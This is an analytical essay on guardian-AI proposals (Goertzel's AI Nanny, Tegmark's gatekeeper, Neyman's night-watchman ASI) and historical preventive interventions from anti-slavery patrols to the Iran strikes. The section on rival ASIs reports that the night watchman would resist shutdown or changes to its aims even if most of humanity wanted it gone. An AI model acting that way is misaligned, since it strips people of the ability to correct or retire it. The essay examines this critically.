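In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel proposed building an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, and using it to postpone anything smarter. He reasoned that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, while nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that will reliably be good for people. The Nanny would keep the planet under control until people learned how to build one. It would use surveillance systems worldwide and command a huge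 number of robots.

Besides blocking technologies that threaten its mission, the Nanny would help to abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of things like food, water, housing and computers. Much of its work therefore wouldn't be prevention, and it would be involved in most of the world's economy.

The Nanny's extra duties also make it easier to accept a long wait for superintelligence. Goertzel imagines someone asking what happens if people learn to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, when the Nanny has 180 years left to run. He answers that nobody will die in the meantime and everyone will be having a pretty good time. Under a guardian that only prevented things, people would go on dying of cancer while it blocked the machines that might cure them. Narrowing a guardian's job therefore makes it less like a ruler, but its ban can do more harm.

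Goertzel finds it conceivable that one party could install the Nanny without asking anybody, or that the most powerful governments could do it by cooperating more closely than they do now. He doesn't insist on the second, though he thinks an open, international and democratic project would make the developers less likely to hide an override for themselves. The Nanny would also have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This is something like a veto, except that the AI predicts how people would vote instead of holding a vote. Taken literally, it might stop the Nanny from operating at all if most people didn't want a Nanny.

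The Nanny's term would last at most 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. It would then cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than directly to people. If people still didn't know how to build a good successor, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Goertzel acknowledges that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo, but he offers no remedy.

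Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would permanently prevent the Singularity, the point at which AI becomes dramatically superhuman and change becomes too fast for anyone to predict. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* adds a version that would end once certain conditions were met. It also reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. That seems plausible for Goertzel's design, because an AI can't predict what a majority would oppose without understanding a great deal about what people value.

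### Tegmark's gatekeeper

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarizes for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. One of them has a much narrower guardian called the gatekeeper, a superintelligence that stops anyone from building a second one and otherwise meddles as little as it can. People in this future have plenty of robot helpers slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

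The gatekeeper enforces one rule and doesn't provide housing. But in Conn's summary, nobody authorizes it and nothing ends it. In another of Tegmark's futures, called "1984", a human surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Most people would much rather live under the gatekeeper, because a machine whose only goal is to prevent another superintelligence has no reason to arrest people for what they write. But the gatekeeper still permanently stops people from building a second superintelligence, just as the state in "1984" stops them from building a first. An enforcer can interfere very little in daily life and still determine something very important about the long-term future.

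An AI that rarely interferes can still have a broad purpose. Tegmark's "protector god" aims to maximize human happiness, but it intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. If it quietly prevented a marriage or an election victory, nobody would notice that it had decided the outcome.

### Neyman's night watchman

Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, assumes that developers have more or less learned to make AI systems do what they intend. The remaining danger in this scenario comes from people. The United States and China are racing to build ASI, which they expect to do within a year or two, and the losing side might start a nuclear war to avoid being at the other's mercy. Neyman suggests that a leading country or, better, a coalition build an ASI whose only job is to keep the peace. The name comes from the night-watchman state, one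 that only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Neyman later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering much the same idea in 2022.

| | What it may do | Who authorizes it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Block threatening technologies; help abolish disease, death and scarcity | One party acting alone, or powerful governments together | It cedes control to a smarter AI within 200 years, unless people relaunch it |
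| Gatekeeper | Stop other superintelligences | Nobody in particular | It doesn't |
| Night watchman | Keep the peace among states, block rival ASIs and several kinds of premature commitment | Ideally all the major powers, through an agreed text | The major powers retire it by consensus |

#### Invasions and bioterror

In Neyman's example, Russia prepares to invade Poland. The night watchman tells Russia that the attack will fail, and if Russia attacks anyway, the night watchman destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. Few people would call that deciding how the world should be arranged. But the night watchman has to know where each country's borders are, and states dispute some of them. China might refuse to sign the agreement unless it makes an exception for Taiwan, an exception Neyman would find sad but perhaps necessary. One reader asked what would happen if Beijing sent police officers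 to arrest people in Taiwan, or if a minority tried to secede from a state that was massacring it.

These questions are hard because a rule against invasion protects whatever borders exist when it takes effect. A night watchman switched on in 1900 would have needed a rule for whether foreign troops helping Indian rebels against Britain counted as invaders, and that rule could have determined how long the British Empire lasted.

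Bioterror is a clearer case because nobody has a legitimate claim to release an engineered virus, and people who want very different futures can agree on that. Vaccine laboratories also handle dangerous viruses, so somebody would have to write rules for them, but governments already do.

#### Surveillance

The night watchman needs enough surveillance to keep the peace, but Neyman wants it to be minimally intrusive. Spotting an army is easy, and Neyman guesses that spotting a bioterrorist would be a little harder but manageable. A reader proposed AI inspectors that would look only for self-replicating weapons and then forget everything except the official report, whereas human inspectors can't forget what else they saw in a house. Another reader replied that people should distrust any promise to search only for bioweapons, because even if the searches began honestly, they would set a precedent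 that others could use.

A night watchman that sees enough to catch bioterrorists will also see people planning ordinary murders, which Neyman leaves to national police. If the promise holds, the watchman might know about a murder an hour beforehand and do nothing. The victims' families would surely demand that it act next time. If it did, it would soon have to decide which crimes matter in every country, including countries where people disagree about what should be a crime.

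#### Rival ASIs and its own survival

Neyman considers other ASIs the biggest threat to the night watchman's ability to keep the peace. It would therefore stop training runs that might produce one, or audit the resulting AI to make sure it won't do anything the night watchman would want to prevent. To avoid the gatekeeper's stagnation, the night watchman would keep improving itself, which would let it safely allow others to build more capable AI. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy.

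The night watchman would have to do more than prevent harm. Suppose a laboratory in Toronto builds a perfectly safe ASI and wants to use it only for medicine. The night watchman would have to block it or secure its cooperation because the ASI would be able to resist the night watchman. On most philosophical accounts of liability, the developers wouldn't be liable to defensive harm. The night watchman would also set the pace of everyone else's progress, since nobody could build more than it could supervise.

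The night watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed in advance, because a guardian that any hacker could switch off would be useless. But if most of humanity came to want it gone and the procedures didn't allow for that, it would resist them too. Huemer found the same supremacy in the usual idea of a government's authority, except that no revolution could succeed against the night watchman.

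#### Claims to space

Neyman imagines that in 1700 England gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way except Earth. We wouldn't honour that treaty now. Its signatories didn't speak for everyone alive at the time or for future people, and they had no idea how much they were giving away. So if Singapore traded resources on Earth for a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the night watchman should stop the probes.

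A commenter thought this duty was unnecessary because people would ignore such a claim, as most countries ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal. That objection is weaker if Singapore's probes have already arrived and built defences.

Still, landing a probe on an empty planet injures nobody. Judging that a country has taken too much this way requires a view about what share each country deserves and when it may claim that share. Neyman admits to having no worked-out account of how space should open up to claims over time. Until someone supplies one, the night watchman would be reserving most of the universe without a process for allocating it.

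#### Lock-in and extortion

The night watchman would also prevent lock-in, in which somebody fixes a large part of the future in a way that later people can't undo. Neyman's main worry is a dictatorship that AI systems enforce forever. Stopping this could prevent a terrible harm, but it requires judging which governments are too entrenched. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. Most people would call that a safeguard, though it has the same form as a dictator's unamendable decree, and the night watchman would need a standard of good government to tell them apart.

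A rule against extortion needs even more interpretation. Neyman would forbid the United States from threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A reader objected that most negotiation involves leverage, and that few nations would want to give theirs up. The pictures are a fairly easy case because the only reason to draw them is that the other side would hate it. But whether threatening a 50% tariff is extortion or ordinary trade policy depends on whether other countries are entitled to sell their goods cheaply in the United States, and the night watchman would need a theory of fair trade to decide that.

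### Interpreting, amending and retiring the night watchman

Neyman expects disputes over the details and compares resolving them to the work of courts. A panel of people, AIs, or people with AI assistants could decide what an unclear rule means. The night watchman could also simulate a chosen panel and follow its verdict, or do what the world powers would agree to in a fair bargain weighted by how much power each has. These methods could give different results, so choosing one already settles part of the dispute. If China and the Philippines disagreed over fishing, a panel might side with the Philippines, while a bargain weighted by power would nearly always favour China.

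Another reader doubted that better judges would help much. Powerful states have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though they could always find people with little stake in the outcome. An ASI might judge no more wisely than a good human judge, and it would change this mainly because a state couldn't defy it.

The founders could also provide a way to amend the night watchman's duties or retire it. Neyman thinks this should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rules shouldn't name the United States or China, since they may not matter much in 100 years. A treaty that still gave the Vatican great power because it was once important would be a similar mistake. But somebody would have to define a major power, and a definition based on wealth would favour different countries from one based on population.

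The night watchman continues unless every major power wants to retire it, which becomes less likely with each power that has to agree. If there are five, each with an independent 80% chance of favouring retirement, all five will favour it only about 33% of the time. A power that benefits from the existing arrangement has a particular reason to refuse. Goertzel's Nanny, by contrast, stops after 200 years unless people start it again.

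*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* gives a reason not to make amendment too easy. It argues that an aligned ASI must either have fixed values or remain open to correction by its masters. People would have to get fixed values right beforehand, while whoever first gets control of a correctable ASI could use it to take over the world. Neyman's procedure aims for something in between, an ASI that accepts corrections only from all the major powers together. The essay allows that such a middle ground may exist but considers it a long way off, and recommends a global moratorium on superintelligence instead.

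Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reaches a similar conclusion about plans for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. Except for not building superintelligence at all, every plan Mowshowitz knows of either involves something worse than handing over control or would quickly fail. A moratorium would avoid the danger of a corrupted guardian, but people would have to enforce it themselves, which would require inspections and chip registers.

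Neyman also suggests dividing the job. One system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision is within the night watchman's remit, and a third could carry it out. Or a Chinese night watchman could oversee America and its allies while an American one oversaw everyone else. If the American system then tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to stop the American one, somebody would still have to decide between them. One commenter preferred night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to one they liked, but a dangerous project could move as well.

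### What the major powers' agreement adds

Several readers couldn't see why anyone who had solved alignment would build only a night watchman. One suggested building an ASI to maximize flourishing instead. Another argued that nobody should trust an ASI to settle wars if extinction is still a real possibility, and that people should be more ambitious if it isn't.

Neyman wants the night watchman's job to be narrow because governments that disagree about what counts as flourishing may still agree that they don't want a nuclear war. Goertzel, by contrast, wanted a limited AI largely because it would be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, and that reason no longer applies once alignment is solved. In Neyman's proposal, a narrow job makes permission easier to obtain, but permission is still required. The major powers would first agree on a text setting out the night watchman's duties.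 They would then need enough access to the AI's training to check that it had learned that text and that nobody had inserted a secret way to control it. In March 2026, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly thought that the most valuable early deal would be for America and China to build a joint "consensus" AI.

Neyman cites the US Constitution as a precedent for the compromise. Its framers settled disputes about representation and the slave trade because nearly any union was better for the states than none. The precedent is uncomfortable because the settlement prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people until 1808, and nobody consulted the enslaved people. If an exception for Taiwan got China to sign, the Taiwanese could reasonably compare their position to that of the enslaved people.

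Neyman's objection to the Milky Way treaty also applies here. If the major powers of 1700 couldn't speak for other people or future generations, it is hard to see why today's major powers can do so when they install an ASI that nobody can remove without their consent. The night watchman takes much less from future people than a treaty giving away the galaxy, and its founders could retire it. But it would still have permission only from the strongest governments, not from everyone affected. Buchanan and Keohane thought that even institutions like the WTO needed more than governments' consent.

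Agreement also can't guarantee that the night watchman will stay within the agreed terms. A commenter pointed to experiments in which training an AI on one narrow behaviour changed its values more generally, and inferred that a night watchman would have goals beyond its job and couldn't be politically neutral. Another commenter didn't believe that an AI could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

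### Whether a bare ban leaves the future open

If the founders dropped every doubtful duty and kept only the ban on building a superintelligence, the night watchman should lock in even less than the full version, which Neyman expects to lock in almost nothing. But the ban alone would still affect who has power and how people live.

Stopping others from building dangerous AGI affects who keeps the technology. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post about the scenario on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says they could control the hardware because the companies and factories that supply the chips are all in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". The governments could tell these suppliers to sell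 only to licensed customers, and could trace an estimated 98.5% of the chips that already exist. A university in Brazil would then need a licence from a system that Washington and Beijing run. Ten years of this could leave Brazil further behind, even if nobody intended it to.

Some people would also lose more from a ban than others. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent one in ten of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of eight billion deaths by more than 0.75 percentage points. But a patient with a year to live would gain very little from the delay, and a superintelligence might have saved their life. A healthy twenty-year-old would probably choose the delay. The enforcer has to side with one of them, even if its only purpose is to prevent extinction.

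If the guardian also stops wars, it changes every later negotiation. A commenter on Neyman's post observed that the possibility of war shapes geopolitics today as a last resort. If war becomes impossible, negotiations depend heavily on what countries are left with when talks fail. On Earth, this might be the property they already have. That would hurt a country with a strong army and a weak economy, and help one that holds disputed territory, since it would no longer have any reason to discuss giving it back. In space, nobody owns most of the resources, so there is no present distribution to fall back on. The major powers might refuse to sign until they knew how the night watchman would treat these claims, and the founders would then have to settle the questions that Neyman hopes to leave for later.

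Somebody must also decide when the ban ends. A fixed date like Goertzel's could be far too early or too late. A condition such as "when superintelligence is safe" needs someone to judge whether it has been met, and if that judge comes from a laboratory that expects to build the first superintelligence, the laboratory can end the ban when it is ahead.

### Inaction, side effects and chosen ends

Declining to act also affects who gets what. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with a model of America and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and has a 50% chance of winning an overwhelming advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Suppose each country cares about proportional gains, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each country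 as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. If they agreed to split the resources, each would get 5,000.

An even split appeals to two competing governments only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning the race. Once one of them is nearly certain to win, it has little reason to share. So if they put off the question of sharing until they are wiser, one may already be too far ahead to want a deal. Forethought recognizes that rash early deals could also do great damage, and is cautious about which ones to encourage.

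If world-shaping means anything that affects the long-term future, then everyone does it, including people who leave AGI developers alone. For example, a passer-by who takes a drunk driver's keys may change who the driver marries. A useful distinction must therefore depend on something other than large effects.

Philosophers often distinguish what people intend from what they only foresee. A dentist foresees that drilling a tooth will hurt but would happily use a painless method, whereas a torturer would not. Similarly, we can ask whether the people behind an AGI ban would accept an equally effective version that gave them no advantage. If a laboratory blocks its rivals and then refuses to let them use even its harmless medical AI, the advantage begins to look like the purpose of the ban.

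The distinction between intended and foreseen effects helps separate someone who wants to prevent extinction from someone who wants to run the world, but it does less to excuse a guardian's monopoly on superintelligence. The night watchman would stop the safe ASI in Toronto because it keeps the peace by remaining the strongest, and those who rely on the distinction usually count a person's chosen means as intended. If Brazil loses ten years of growth, Brazilians lose just as much whether Washington intended the loss or only foresaw it, and they have much the same reason to demand a say beforehand.

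### Making the line between prevention and world-shaping usable

People who distinguish preventing from ruling draw the line in different places. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* separates keeping humanity's options open from positively steering its trajectory. It puts slowing the growth of AI capabilities in the first group, and preventing disasters smaller than extinction in the second, along with decisions about space. By that division, stopping an ordinary invasion counts as steering, whereas Neyman treats it as the central case of keeping the peace.

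For questions of authorization, it would be more useful to look at what each of a guardian's duties requires it to judge. A guardian can recognize a plan to release a lethal virus without a view of the ideal society, but it needs some idea of a fair claim to Mars to recognize an unfair one. A duty is close to pure prevention if people who want very different futures would identify the same acts as violations. Preventing bioterror passes this test easily and preventing most invasions passes it, but preventing lock-in or extortion fails it outside the most extreme cases.

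A guardian's founders should also be able to show that each of its powers is necessary. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) comes close to this standard. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an ASI to stop distant colonists from destroying the universe, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or seizing what belongs to others. Punishing them afterwards wouldn't work, because news of a crime in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. The paper acknowledges that the proposal would be a lock-in event, but argues that it may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. This is a better claim than saying the guardian would have no effect on the future, because critics can test it by looking for a less restrictive option that would work as well. One optional feature, letting the ASI collect taxes to pay for public goods,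 seems to fail that test, because stopping someone from destroying the universe doesn't require a tax.

The same proposal depends on engineers providing strong guarantees that the ASI will enforce only its narrow code. If they can't, Forethought would probably oppose it. Without such guarantees, people would be authorizing whatever the guardian is able to do, however short its list of duties. Outsiders would also need to be able to check the guarantees, since a government has no reason to trust a rival's claims about what the rival's ASI can't do.

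Founders could reduce the side effects, for example by letting every country use the strongest permitted AI on equal terms and by compensating those who lose most from the ban. They could also let people who don't profit from the ban decide when to end it. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* relies on whoever ends the danger to hand the larger questions back. A guardian whose powers lapsed on a set date, unless a wider group than its founders renewed them, would reduce that reliance. The gatekeeper's single rule is narrower than anything Neyman proposes, but because it never expires, its founders would be deciding for all future generations.

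## Historical interventions that stayed limited or turned into rule

A guardian whose powers lapse on a set date would reassure people only if they expected the guardian to give up power on that date. Many critics of preventive intervention wouldn't expect this, because they argue that whoever sets out to stop one danger keeps finding reasons to stay and ends up governing. If they are right, step 3 of the argument fails in practice even if it is sound in principle.

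Nobody has yet destroyed an AGI project, but governments have been promising narrow interventions against other dangers for two centuries.

| Intervention | Declared aim | Authority claimed | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave ships (Britain) | End the Atlantic slave trade | Treaties, and British statutes where treaties failed | About 60 years from 1807 | The trade stopped in the 1860s |
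| Lagos (Britain) | End slave exports from the port | An exiled king's request, then treaties | 1851–1960 | Colony, then part of independent Nigeria |
| Iraq (US, Britain and others) | Remove banned weapons, protect civilians | Security Council resolutions, some on disputed readings | 1991–2003, then occupation until June 2004 | New government; US troops left in 2011 |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq (Israel) | Prevent an Iraqi bomb | Self-defence | One raid, June 1981 | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
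| Al Kibar reactor, Syria (Israel) | Prevent a Syrian bomb | None in public at the time | One raid, September 2007 | Syria never rebuilt it |
| Iran (Israel and the US) | Prevent an Iranian bomb; from February 2026, also regime change | Pre-emptive self-defence | Since June 2025 | Unresolved in December 2026 |
| East Pakistan (India) | Stop attacks and let refugees go home | Self-defence | December 1971 to March 1972 | Independent Bangladesh |
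| Uganda (Tanzania) | Repel an invasion, then remove Idi Amin | Self-defence | Late 1978 to 1981 | Disputed election, then civil war |
| Cambodia (Vietnam) | Stop Khmer Rouge attacks | Self-defence, then a treaty with the government it installed | December 1978 to September 1989 | The installed party kept power |
| Two Anthropic models (US) | Keep foreign nationals from using them | Export-control law | 18 days in June 2026 | The models returned, but informal approval of releases continued |

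### Slave ships and the port of Lagos

In March 1816, a British naval vessel stopped a French slave ship, *Le Louis*, off West Africa, although the two countries were at peace. Eight British servicemen and three of the French crew reportedly died in the fight, and a British court in Sierra Leone upheld the capture. According to the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, tried to argue that slave traders were enemies of humanity, much like pirates. Had the argument succeeded, Britain could have policed the trade without anyone's permission, because any navy may seize a pirate.

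Sir William Scott, the judge who heard the appeal, disagreed. In *Le Louis*, which the High Court of Admiralty decided in December 1817, he reversed the capture because no British statute could take away foreigners' rights under the law of nations. European ministers had condemned the slave trade at the Congress of Vienna. *The Laws of War, Affecting Commerce and Shipping* quotes Scott's reply that even such eminent people couldn't override established law with a declaration. He accepted that ending the trade would be a great good, but denied that a country gains a right to search other countries' ships merely because it means to use the right well.

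A captain who boards a slave ship, frees the captives and sails away has not governed anyone, yet Scott still required authorization from the ship's own state. This is hard to accept morally, because a slave trader is about as liable to defensive harm as anyone can be, and the captives had never agreed that France should decide who could rescue them. But the ruling did push Britain to seek authorization through treaties with Portugal and Spain in 1817 and the Netherlands in 1818. These let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships, and judges from both countries decided what happened to captured vessels.

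Negotiation took decades and left gaps. The United States didn't agree to mutual searches until 1862. When Portugal and Brazil failed to keep their promises, Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slavers in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, with or without those governments' consent. British warships entered Brazilian harbours in 1850, and within months Brazil outlawed the trade again and this time enforced the ban. By the 1860s the navy had captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, though traders had carried well over two million others across the Atlantic in the same period.

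Britain's navy continuously enforced the ban on the Atlantic slave trade for about sixty years, but this never led Britain to rule Brazil or Portugal. The navy could enforce the ban at sea and leave, and once the importing countries closed their markets, there was little left to enforce.

On land, however, Britain's campaign against the slave trade led it to replace a ruler. In December 1851, a British force attacked Lagos, whose king, Kosoko, had refused to stop exporting slaves. Fifteen people on the British side died and 75 were wounded. The British installed a rival, Akitoye, who signed a treaty on January 1, 1852, abolishing the trade. A British consul then had to keep Akitoye in power, because Kosoko had escaped to the nearby town of Epe and still wanted the throne back.

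In August 1861, under threat of bombardment, Akitoye's son Dosunmu signed Lagos over to Queen Victoria. The first article of the *Treaty with Lagos, 1861* states that the transfer was meant to better enable her to protect the inhabitants, end the slave trade, and prevent neighbouring kingdoms from going to war to capture slaves. Britain then governed Lagos for 99 years.

Lagos is the clearest example of prevention becoming rule, though the slave trade wasn't Britain's only reason for intervening. *The Lagos Consulate, 1851–1861* (2009) also lists the encouragement of other trade, missionary ambition, rivalry with France and the weakness of the local monarchy. Some of the people involved had wanted influence there from the beginning, so one could say that Britain didn't drift from prevention into empire. But that distinction wouldn't have helped someone in Lagos decide in 1851 whether to trust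 a promise that the British only wanted to stop the slave ships, because sincere abolitionists and ambitious merchants supported the same attack.

### Iraq and the problem of proving an absence

When the Security Council ended the 1991 Gulf War, it demanded that Iraq give up its chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons work and longer-range missiles. Inspectors would check, and economic sanctions would remain until Iraq complied. The United States, Britain and France also began flying patrols to keep Iraqi aircraft away from the Kurds in the north, and later from Shia areas in the south. They relied on a resolution that required Iraq to stop repressing civilians but did not mention no-fly zones.

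The effort to disarm Iraq worked better for several years than almost anyone realized. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. But Iraq had lied to inspectors so often that few governments believed it. In 1998, Congress made replacing Saddam Hussein's government official American policy, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no significant banned stockpiles when the invasion began four months later.

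An enforcer can have trouble stopping even after it has succeeded. Suppose inspectors think it equally likely that a country does or doesn't have a hidden weapons programme, and that each inspection has a 30% chance of finding one if it exists. After *n* inspections that find nothing, the probability of a hidden programme is

P = 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

Five clean inspections bring this down to 14%, and it takes 13 to get below 1%. If the country obstructs them so that each inspection has only a 10% chance of finding a project, getting below 1% takes 44. How long enforcement lasts therefore depends on how sure the enforcer wants to be. An enforcer who fears extinction will want to be far surer that no AGI project exists than the Clinton administration needed to be about nerve gas.

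The occupation went well beyond disarmament. The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq until June 2004, dissolved the army, barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs and capped income tax at 15%. Many of the dismissed soldiers had guns and no pay, and some joined the insurgency that kept American troops in the country until 2011. The troops returned in 2014 to fight Islamic State, which had grown out of that insurgency. The tax cap was unrelated to chemical weapons, just as Sally's $50 is unrelated to saving the sinking boat in Huemer's example, but once the Americans had removed the government, somebody had to set a tax rate.

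Iraq supports the objection less than the invasion suggests. For twelve years, the United States and its allies enforced a weapons ban without governing Iraqis. The Kurds used allied protection to set up their own government. American leaders chose to invade after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they could have continued the inspections instead. The history does show that a ban may work without appearing to, and that people who can't tell whether weapons are gone or hidden may turn to a larger intervention.

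### The raids on Osirak and Al Kibar

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The raid lasted minutes, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin presented it as the start of a policy, saying future Israeli governments would follow the precedent. Even so, Israel took no part in governing Iraq.

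In 2005 the political scientist Dan Reiter questioned the long-standing use of Osirak as proof that a single strike can end a nuclear programme. He pointed out that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on interviews with Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that the raid on the reactor had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but it also set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. A decade later, despite a great deal of waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. He is a disputed witness, but other accounts agree that the effort grew.

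A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose a project has *R* years of work left, a strike destroys *L* years' worth of it, and the owners then work *m* times as hard. They will finish in (R + L)/m years, so the strike gains time only if

m < 1 + L/R

If five years of work remained and the strike destroyed three years of progress, increasing the effort by 60% would cancel the delay, and any larger increase would produce the bomb sooner than if there had been no strike. A strike is much harder to make up for when the work is almost finished. In the earlier example of a rival about to train an AGI, destroying its cluster delayed the rival by about 15 months when training efficiency was tripling every year. If only one month of work remained, the rival would need to work 16 times as hard to cancel that delay.

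Waiting until late also makes the threat easier to recognize and leaves time to ask other people. But it is dangerous because the defender has to know when the last month begins. If outsiders can't tell, they will be tempted to strike years early, when their targets can most easily recover.

Al Kibar is a better example of a strike that needed no follow-up. Israel destroyed the building in September 2007, and international inspectors later concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Israel kept quiet about the strike, which spared Syria a public humiliation that would have forced it to respond. Syria had built the reactor in secret with North Korean help, so it couldn't easily replace it, and it was soon fighting a civil war. Someone who melted the GPUs would be in nearly the opposite position, since chip designs are widespread and the whole world would notice.

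### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and commanders on June 13, 2025. Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025) reproduces a parliamentary briefing on the attack. Israel called the attack "pre-emptive", saying Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon". Iran denied that it planned to build one. The United States bombed the sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on June 22, and President Trump declared Iran's nuclear programme obliterated. A ceasefire followed within days, and for a while the intervention looked purely preventive.

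Eight months later they attacked again, two days after nuclear talks in Geneva ended without a breakthrough, as Dutch Caribbean News reported in *US, Israel bomb Iran*. This time the declared aims included regime change, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The first strikes, on February 28, 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba replaced him, so the system of government survived. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, had doubted from the start that bombing alone could achieve these aims, and wrote in *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* that the attackers would face many unknowns.

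The strikes haven't removed the danger that justified them. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that, according to experts, the main sites were badly damaged but Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% to make up to ten bombs after further processing. By September, experts were also worried about Pickaxe Mountain, another site, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

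Bombing can also make a programme harder to see. By November, the UN's nuclear inspectors were still asking for access to a key site, and the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026). The reward suggests that the US government wasn't sure it had destroyed the programme. Azadeh Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026) describes a related change in Iran's nuclear doctrine, from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. Latency means openly keeping the ability to build a bomb without building one, while ambiguity leaves outsiders unsure what the country is doing, giving them reason to assume the worst.

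A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June stopped the heaviest fighting, but the United States struck Iran again on November 7 while Trump claimed progress in talks, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on December 7 that the talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States said it was blockading Iranian ports.

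In eighteen months, a campaign against centrifuges has grown into a naval blockade and an attempt to change Iran's government. It hasn't turned into rule, since neither attacker governs any of Iran. The objection that prevention becomes permanent rule is wrong about this case so far, but a weaker version is right, which is that people who agreed only to the strikes of June 2025 would not have agreed to most of what followed.

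### Three invasions that stopped mass killing

The invasions of East Pakistan, Uganda and Cambodia all ended governments that were killing large numbers of their own people. The invaders mainly claimed self-defence, and some stayed much longer than others.

India's intervention in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, was the shortest. Pakistan's army began massacring civilians there in March 1971, and about ten million refugees fled to India, which armed Bengali guerrillas. After Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on December 3, India invaded openly and won in thirteen days. Its troops held their farewell parade in Dhaka in March 1972.

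India could leave Bangladesh because a government was ready to take over. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman's party had won a majority in Pakistan's election of December 1970, and the army had started the killing rather than let him take office. He returned from a Pakistani prison in January 1972 and asked India to withdraw its troops. The people India defended had, in effect, already voted on who should govern them, so India didn't need to choose a government for them.

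Tanzania had no successor ready when it overthrew Idi Amin, Uganda's ruler. Amin's army invaded a strip of northern Tanzania in late 1978. The Tanzanians drove it out, then continued to Kampala, the Ugandan capital, which they took in April 1979. They had helped Ugandan exiles agree on a new government, but its first president lasted about two months and its second less than a year. Uganda's army had collapsed, so Tanzanian soldiers stayed until 1981 to keep order. Milton Obote won a disputed election in December 1980, and civil war followed.

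Vietnam invaded Cambodia on December 25, 1978, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border. It took Phnom Penh two weeks later and stayed for almost eleven years, running the country through a government it had installed. The Khmer Rouge, who had caused well over a million deaths, retreated to the Thai border, where China supplied them. As long as they could come back, Vietnam could plausibly say that leaving would return Cambodia to them. When the last Vietnamese troops left in September 1989, the prime minister was Hun Sen, who had risen under the occupation. He stayed in office until 2023, keeping power even when his title changed for a time.

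International bodies gave little credit to any of the three invaders. The UN General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal when India was about to win, and it kept giving Cambodia's seat to the Khmer Rouge or a coalition that included them. Countries had reasonable motives for voting this way, since small countries fear invasion by large ones. But requiring the Assembly's permission would have left Pol Pot in power. These cases support step 1 of the argument and suggest that an act isn't necessarily wrong just because it lacked official authorization.

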